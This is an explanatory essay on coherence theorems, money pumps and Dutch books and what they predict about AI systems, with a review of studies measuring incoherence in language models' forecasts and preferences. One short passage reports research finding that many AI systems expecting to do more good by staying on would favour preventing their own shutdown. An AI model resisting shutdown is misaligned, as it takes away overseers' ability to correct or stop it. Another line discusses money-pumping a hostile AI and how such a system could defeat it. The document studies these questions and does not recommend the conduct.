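An agent can violate completeness by declining to compare two options. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes an agent that prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither, it has what he calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent these preferences. The egg and the album would need the same score, and so would the album and the egg with a dollar, but the egg with a dollar would need a higher score than the egg alone.

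Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and of Savage, don't involve losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The case for the axioms therefore depends on money-pump arguments, and Gustafsson's money pumps for the axioms other than completeness assume that completeness holds.

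Gustafsson's discussion of completeness includes a pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. The agent can take the egg now or go on to choose between the album and the egg less a dollar. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may go on. It also has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so it may then take the egg less a dollar, although it could have had the egg and kept the dollar.

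The agent can avoid this mistake by following Thornley's proposed policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and take the album.

He also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backward from the last one. Such an agent passes up the egg only if it could later get something no worse, so the policy always leaves it an option. The policy also never makes it take something worse than an option the policy forbids, because anything worse than an option forbidden for being worse than the egg is, by transitivity, also worse than the egg and so forbidden too.

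A reader who replied to Thornley offered a theorem that does start from the absence of money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching from any one state of the world to any other, and no round trip costs it money. If it will pay 1 cent to swap an apple for a quince and 1 cent to swap the quince for a pear, it must demand at least 2 cents to swap the pear for an apple. Requiring a price for every swap assumes completeness. The reader agreed that completeness needs separate support but thought Thornley was too strict about what counts as a coherence theorem, since plain-English summaries usually leave out some assumptions.

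Gustafsson could object that the policy relies on options the agent no longer has, whereas on his principles only the options still open should matter. This may be a good objection to calling the policy rational, but it has less force against a prediction about what AI systems will do, because a system that remembers its past choices can follow the policy even if doing so is irrational.

Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness works for his purposes, though he doesn't argue for this. By preferences he means only dispositions to choose, and someone who watches one sequence of choices may see no sign of incompleteness. An agent that passes up the egg and then takes the album over the egg less a dollar looks like one that is indifferent between the egg and the album. An observer could tell them apart by offering each choice afresh many times. If an agent always takes the egg with a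 dollar over the egg, but chooses the album over either one about half the time, no single ranking fits its choices.

Training could also produce complete preferences without any exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for AI systems generally have to pick one of two answers and can't say that they are incomparable. A system trained on such data may learn to rank everything. This is a more direct reason to expect completeness than the money pump, but it depends on how developers collect data, since they could let people say that neither answer is better.

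### Any behavior fits some utility function

Shah objects that the prediction, even if true, would not rule out any behavior, because every system maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to each action it actually takes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to any other action. The same construction works for any other system. Bales makes the same point about an agent like the fruit trader's customer, which may value a different fruit most at each swap.

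On the operationalist reading, a system's preferences are whatever its choices reveal. If the outcomes are whole histories, anything the system could do then counts as coherent. The axioms still constrain an agent that ranks gambles over histories, but an observer can't check those rankings because only one history happens.

The prediction rules out more behavior if it limits what counts as an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers values that depend only on the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a system could always finish with either an apple or a quince, but it finishes with the apple when it starts in one room and the quince when it starts in another. If its values depend only on which fruit it finishes with, it can't strictly prefer either one.

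Ngo doubts that such limits can save the argument. No theorem shows that a capable system must care only about momentary states, and many people care about whole histories, like the writer who wants a book read every year for a thousand years. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state, since a traveler who comes back to San Francisco is older and may be sunburned. We can call the round trip incoherent only if we group outcomes by the features that people consider important. Ngo would rather drop formal coherence as a predictor and ask directly whether a system is goal-directed, which he admits is a subjective judgment.

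*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace illustrates one such connection with two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to move eventually. Similarly, a twitching system might have internal preferences that conflict with its twitching, and if it can notice and correct the conflict, its behavior will change.

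Grace also expects the changes to make systems into more consistent versions of what they already were, that waste less effort working against themselves. For example, a system that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on something like twelve, and is unlikely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. This reply abandons the operationalist reading, because it treats preferences as internal states that behavior may not reveal. It also assumes that the system already has preferences.

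According to Bales, the utility model is informative only if we know something about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. He suggests studying current training methods, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. A system that values every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, would have reason to gather resources and stay switched on, whereas Shah's twitching robot would not.

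Training may supply some of this knowledge. *Math for AI safety* notes that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, encodes an objective explicitly by scoring their actions with a numerical reward. A system whose reward falls whenever it wastes money will probably learn not to trade in circles. But this prediction comes from what the reward measures, not from a theorem about coherence. *Math for AI safety* adds that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

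Predictions about particular dangers need even more assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines Thornley's results on whether an AI would let people switch it off. His conditions include transitivity, backward induction and caring about tampering with the off switch only for its results. Under these conditions, many systems that expect to do more good by staying on would favor preventing shutdown. A money pump might support transitivity, but a system that objected to tampering itself wouldn't lose anything it valued by leaving the switch alone.

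### Predicting coherence from a norm

On the depragmatized readings, incoherence is a contradiction in an agent's valuations or beliefs, so it is a defect even in opinions that never lead to a loss. These readings could therefore support a broader prediction than the pragmatic one, covering credences about the distant past as well as prices for fruit. But the prediction also requires that capable systems correct such defects, and human behavior gives some reason to doubt that. In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, many people violate the independence axiom, and Grace observes that humans are insistently incoherent about it.

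The premise is more plausible for contradictions that a system can recognize. If a system values tickets together at the sum of their separate values, and knows that a ticket on "A or B" pays exactly what separate tickets on A and B pay together, it can easily correct a difference between the two prices. But followers of Dempster–Shafer theory would not accept that the two prices must be equal, so even a very capable system might keep them different on principle.

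Developers who want accurate forecasts have a reason to correct a system's incoherent credences even if no bookie would exploit them. Training on de Finetti's penalty would favor coherent forecasts, but in the election example coherence reduced the penalty only slightly. A system that learned enough to be nearly certain of the winner would cut its penalty almost to zero, so training would favor knowledge much more strongly than coherence.

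Developers who accept the norm could also train for it directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using conditions from representation theorems to evaluate and train models without labeled answers. One condition is that no Dutch book is possible against a model's probabilities. Another is that the model's choices within a budget don't form a cycle, like that of the shopper who bought each basket when the other was cheaper. If developers adopt such training, AI systems may become coherent because people consider incoherence a defect, even if it never cost anyone money.

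### What would count against each prediction

| Reading | What it predicts | Axioms it supports | Where it applies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Systems will stop accepting sure losses that cost more than the repair | Probability axioms and transitivity; independence given complete preferences; completeness only for systems that ignore past refusals | Repeated trades, or training that penalizes waste | Capable systems keep losing heavily in familiar trades although a repair is cheap |
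| Depragmatized | Systems will remove inconsistencies they can recognize, if they satisfy norms of consistency | Probability axioms; transitivity if preferring means judging better | Any opinion or valuation, even when nothing is at stake | Capable systems recognize that two payoffs are the same and still value them differently |
| Operationalist, with whole histories as outcomes | Nothing | All of them, trivially | Everywhere | Nothing |
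| Operationalist, with outcomes fixed in advance | Choices will fit one ranking, if some other argument shows that systems are coherent | Transitivity and completeness; the others if the choices include gambles | Tests with a fixed list of outcomes | Stable cycles, or gaps that survive small improvements |

The pragmatic reading best supports a prediction about behavior, but that prediction concerns the degree of coherence. The depragmatized readings could cover more cases, but only with a premise about capable minds that none of their defenders set out to establish. Researchers testing for coherence also have to specify which axioms they are testing. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, a weaker condition than obeying all the axioms of expected utility theory.

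Yudkowsky's version is hard to refute with a single example. If people find a violation in a powerful system, a defender can say that the optimization wasn't strong enough, and if they find none, some may still be hidden. A fairer test would fix the search method in advance and apply it to a series of increasingly capable systems. If the number of violations fell only where they had hurt the systems' results in training or use, that would support the pragmatic explanation. If violations fell just as fast among opinions that had never affected a reward or a trade, and no one had trained for coherence directly, that would suggest that capable systems remove contradictions for some other reason.

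## Evidence from the forecasts and preferences of language models

Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on language models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models the same questions and used the same method to search all their answers for Dutch books.

For each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), Andrews and Sarkar gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a given range. They measured returns in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much the stock usually moves in a day, and divided them into four bands: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These bands can be combined into 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1", leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model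 couldn't see its other answers.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar treated each probability as a betting quotient and had a computer find the most profitable Dutch book. Suppose the model's probability for event i is pᵢ and a bettor buys bᵢ tickets on it, with negative numbers for sales. In outcome j, the bettor's profit is

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ),

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The computer chooses the stakes that make the profit in the worst outcome as large as possible. Ignoring minus signs, the stakes can add up to at most 1, since otherwise the bettor could double any profit by doubling the stakes. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. By de Finetti's theorem, the answer is 0 if and only if the forecasts are coherent.

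In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 higher. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow band and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

The largest guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single probability. In the example, raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the highest by 0.0111 makes them add up. By the same measure, the election prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 are 0.033 from the nearest coherent prices of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3.

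The guaranteed profit can't exceed this distance. Under any coherent forecasts, the bettor's average profit on a ticket is at most the stake times the gap between the model's price and the coherent one. The stakes add up to at most 1, so the total average profit is at most the largest gap, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that the best set of bets reaches this limit.

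Nobody placed any bets or could have traded at the models' prices. Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits as a measure of incoherence, not as financial returns. Since the profit equals a distance, they could have reported the distance without mentioning a bettor. Their use of the Dutch book therefore fits a depragmatized reading. It also avoids the dispute over the package principle, because they don't claim that a model would or should accept the three bets together.

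But they call coherence a property of a model's responses, which may not match its "true" beliefs. Unlike Christensen, they don't claim to have found defective beliefs, and they don't define a model's beliefs by its stated prices, as an operationalist would.

### How the models compared

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The mean guaranteed profit against it was 0.002 per unit staked, and the profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could account for only 0.00005, because the models gave their answers to four decimal places.

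Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, almost 100 times as much. Since profit equals distance, making this model's forecasts for a stock-day coherent would on average require changing at least one of them by about 0.20.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average Brier scores, which work like de Finetti's penalty, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could reliably tell 101 apart by coherence but only 32 by accuracy.

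Even so, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. This doesn't show that coherence makes forecasts accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent would be perfectly coherent. The scores may also overstate some models' accuracy, because their training data may have included the days they were forecasting.

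### One question at a time

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes answers incoherent. When they asked about all 14 events in a single prompt, the guaranteed profit fell to about what rounding could produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced the profit, but pairing events with a weaker logical connection increased it. The model can evidently make its forecasts coherent when it considers them together.

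Chance explains little of the incoherence. For 95 percent of the questions, the model gave the same answer on all five attempts, and averaging its answers reduced the incoherence only modestly.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases increasing the profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar tried adding seven notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way," and most made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Coherence fell most when the person reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent or said "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." A person's optimism might be weak evidence that a stock will rise, but evidence should move linked forecasts together, so it doesn't justify the incoherence.

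Relevant information could also make the forecasts less coherent. Naming the company had this effect, and adding a news headline had a much larger one. Forecasts were also less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, even when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events the same.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast using questions about politics, technology and entertainment. One rule they tested was that a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, they could make Dutch books in over half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

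When a model gives conflicting answers in two conversations, it is unclear whether any single agent is being inconsistent. In Christensen's example, a married couple loses money although neither spouse is irrational, and two conversations with a model are like the spouses in that they don't share a memory. But the spouses may start from different assumptions, whereas Andrews and Sarkar's sessions used the same model and data. Someone who relies on a model for linked forecasts needs them to be consistent with each other, whether or not the model counts as a single agent.

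### Whether predicting the next word rules out coherence

A language model works by assigning probabilities to the words that could come next in a text, and then choosing the likeliest or drawing one at random. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any system that works this way will give incoherent answers. Suppose a model's word probabilities reflect three hypotheses about two events, A and B, that can't both happen:

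| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. If someone asks for the probability of A, the model's most likely answer is 30 percent, and for B it is 40 percent. But for "A or B" the most likely answer is 30 percent, because two of the hypotheses agree on it and have a combined weight of 0.60. If tickets pay 100 dollars, a bookie can sell the model a ticket on A for 30 dollars and one on B for 40, buy a ticket on "A or B" for 30, and keep 40 dollars. A person with the same uncertainty could average the three hypotheses and answer 21, 25 and 46 percent, which is coherent.

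Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.40 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.20 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. If it samples its answers, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.60 each. If it picks the likeliest answer, it makes all three choices every time. This is the voting paradox, with hypotheses in place of voters.

Goldstein assumes that the model's word probabilities respect the meanings of sentences, and that the model spreads probability over several answers. He defends the second assumption by arguing that training rewards a model for matching the variety in its training text. Andrews and Sarkar's results cast doubt on that assumption, at least for GPT-OSS-120B. They used a setting that lets answers vary, so if GPT-OSS-120B had been as unsure as the model in the table, it would often have changed its answer.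 Most of the incoherence they found must therefore have another source.

Goldstein also accepts that a model can be coherent within one conversation, because its earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing. His argument therefore applies to a model across separate conversations. He concludes that systems like these can't become expected utility maximizers, and suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI. This tactic would fail against a system that recorded its trades and checked new offers against them.

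Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, attributes incoherent probabilities to the training objective. Suppose two equally prolific writers produce a body of text, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. Their styles differ, so a question in the first style has a 60 percent chance of coming from the first writer, and a question in the second style has a 40 percent chance. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.60 in one style and 0.40 in the other. A bookie can buy a ticket on the claim from the model at 0.40, sell it back at 0.60, and keep 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a bigger model wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

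Dragonevskiy answers the objection that the model is right to treat style as evidence about the author. He argues that a user's choice of wording or format is no evidence about the claim, and that nothing in the training objective leads the model to learn this. The theorem is simple and seems sound, but it concerns an idealized model trained only to predict text, and developers train chatbots further before release.

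Dragonevskiy's experiments deserve less weight than the larger studies, since they are one author's work on models with at most 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models were nearly coherent within one question format, but across two formats the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model, 0.064 for the largest, and only 0.021 for one of middle size. The largest model's near-perfect coherence within a format is also less impressive than it looks, because it assigned near-certainty to nearly every answer.

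### What incoherence costs when there is no bookie

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies coherence over time in statistical models and small neural networks rather than chatbots. In the paper, a model counts as coherent if its present forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.60 today but expects tomorrow's forecast to average 0.50. By the paper's formula, a bookie can guarantee a profit of at most 0.10/1.10, or about 9 percent, of the model's money.

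They then looked at a task without a bookie, in which a model has to decide what data to collect next. Two standard formulas for the value of new data always agree if the model is coherent. For eight approximate models in 1,000 simulated problems, the formulas disagreed on 26 to 80 percent of decisions.

The more incoherent a model was, the more its incoherence distorted its estimates of the data's value. But the loss from a disagreement was unrelated to the degree of incoherence and depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet the loss from a disagreement was more than eight times as large for one as for the other.

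This complicates the pragmatic reading. A bookie's guaranteed profit depends only on the incoherence, but in a task like this one, an accurate model can be incoherent with little effect on its results. Developers who judge models by their results would then have more reason to improve accuracy than to remove incoherence for its own sake.

### Preferences that mostly fit one ranking

Some evidence suggests that language models have orderly preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fit a single utility ranking for each model and type of outcome to some of the choices, and tested it on the rest. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9 percent.

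Zhou and Ackerman next tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Other models, which did not see the outcomes, judged the entry written for a highly ranked outcome better 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance.

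The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 percent of the time. What a win would fund also affected the models' work, since naming a harmful cause made their entries worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between pairs are no evidence that the outcomes motivate a model. This supports Ngo's suggestion to ask directly whether a system is goal-directed rather than infer it from coherence.

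A model's choices can fit one ranking well and still contain cycles. Suppose a model usually chooses A over B and B over C. If it chooses C over A even once, it has a cycle, although the ranking still predicts almost all its choices.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random errors could explain cycles in models' preferences. Seven freely downloadable models compared items within four sets of 50: jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, the populations of cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model had one ranking and made random errors, then choosing A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time would imply choosing A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more often and by wider margins than random errors could explain, even when the wording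 and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from millions of people with conflicting values. Goldstein's example produces cycles in the same way. A mixture often predicted choices better than a single ranking did, but one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on everything except jokes, where it needed about three. Conflicting values can't be the whole explanation, because some models also needed several rankings for city populations, which have only one correct ranking. Patchy knowledge is a likelier cause there.

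Numerical valuations have a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another. If a model answers that the person would pay 300 dollars for one flight and 240 for another, and both cost 250, it should also answer that the second would have to be 60 dollars cheaper for the person to be indifferent. The two kinds of answer differed by large and persistent amounts, so no single utility function could fit them. An operationalist who defines a valuation as the answer to a question would have to choose which question to use.

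### Training for coherence

These tests don't require knowing the correct answers, so Andrews and Sarkar could apply theirs to returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. They found mean profits between 0.007 and 0.008. *Revealed Rationality*, also by Andrews, gives conditions on Dutch books and spending cycles, and proposes testing whether a model's investment choices fit a single combination of beliefs and utilities. All three tests could supply penalties during training. Each test checks everything its standard of rationality implies for the data, so a model that passes can't fail another test of that standard on the same answers.

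He warns that a model could pass with terrible beliefs and goals. Easy tests can also make models look better than they are. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency in spending, higher than people in comparable experiments, but it only had to divide money between two goods.

Dragonevskiy trained a small model against an artificial trader that profited from its incoherence. In the first experiment, half the runs failed, some because the model gave 0.5 to every claim, which is coherent but useless. After Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccurate answers to questions with known answers, 8 of 10 runs avoided such failures. The typical profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 for models trained only on the task, and the new models were no less accurate.

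### Whether capability has brought coherence

Several results support the prediction that more capable systems will be more coherent. Among the 15 forecasting models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), models obeyed the axioms of expected utility theory more often when they could reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues found that models updating on evidence departed badly from Bayes' rule when they could not reason first. With reasoning, the best models came close to the correct answers in simple cases, but Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code to come close in harder ones.

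But the relationship is loose. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer and generally stronger models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran at its default settings, so some may have reasoned less than they could have. Accuracy at predicting the next day's stock return is also a poor guide to general ability. And reasoning doesn't remove every departure from the axioms. A small reasoning model in Tak and colleagues' study chose gambles almost exactly by their expected value when the odds were given, but strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people do with Ellsberg's urn.

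Most of the remaining incoherence lies between separate conversations. The pragmatic reading can explain this, since users easily notice contradictions within a conversation and developers can easily penalize them, while contradictions between conversations usually have no consequences. The depragmatized readings can explain it too, since a model can remove only the inconsistencies it can recognize, and it can't see its answers from other conversations. Separating the explanations would take an experiment that varied whether incoherence had consequences while keeping it equally visible to the model.

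None of these studies tested the strongest models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026, so it is unknown whether those models are still incoherent across conversations. Andrews and Sarkar's method could settle this without waiting to see which forecasts come true.
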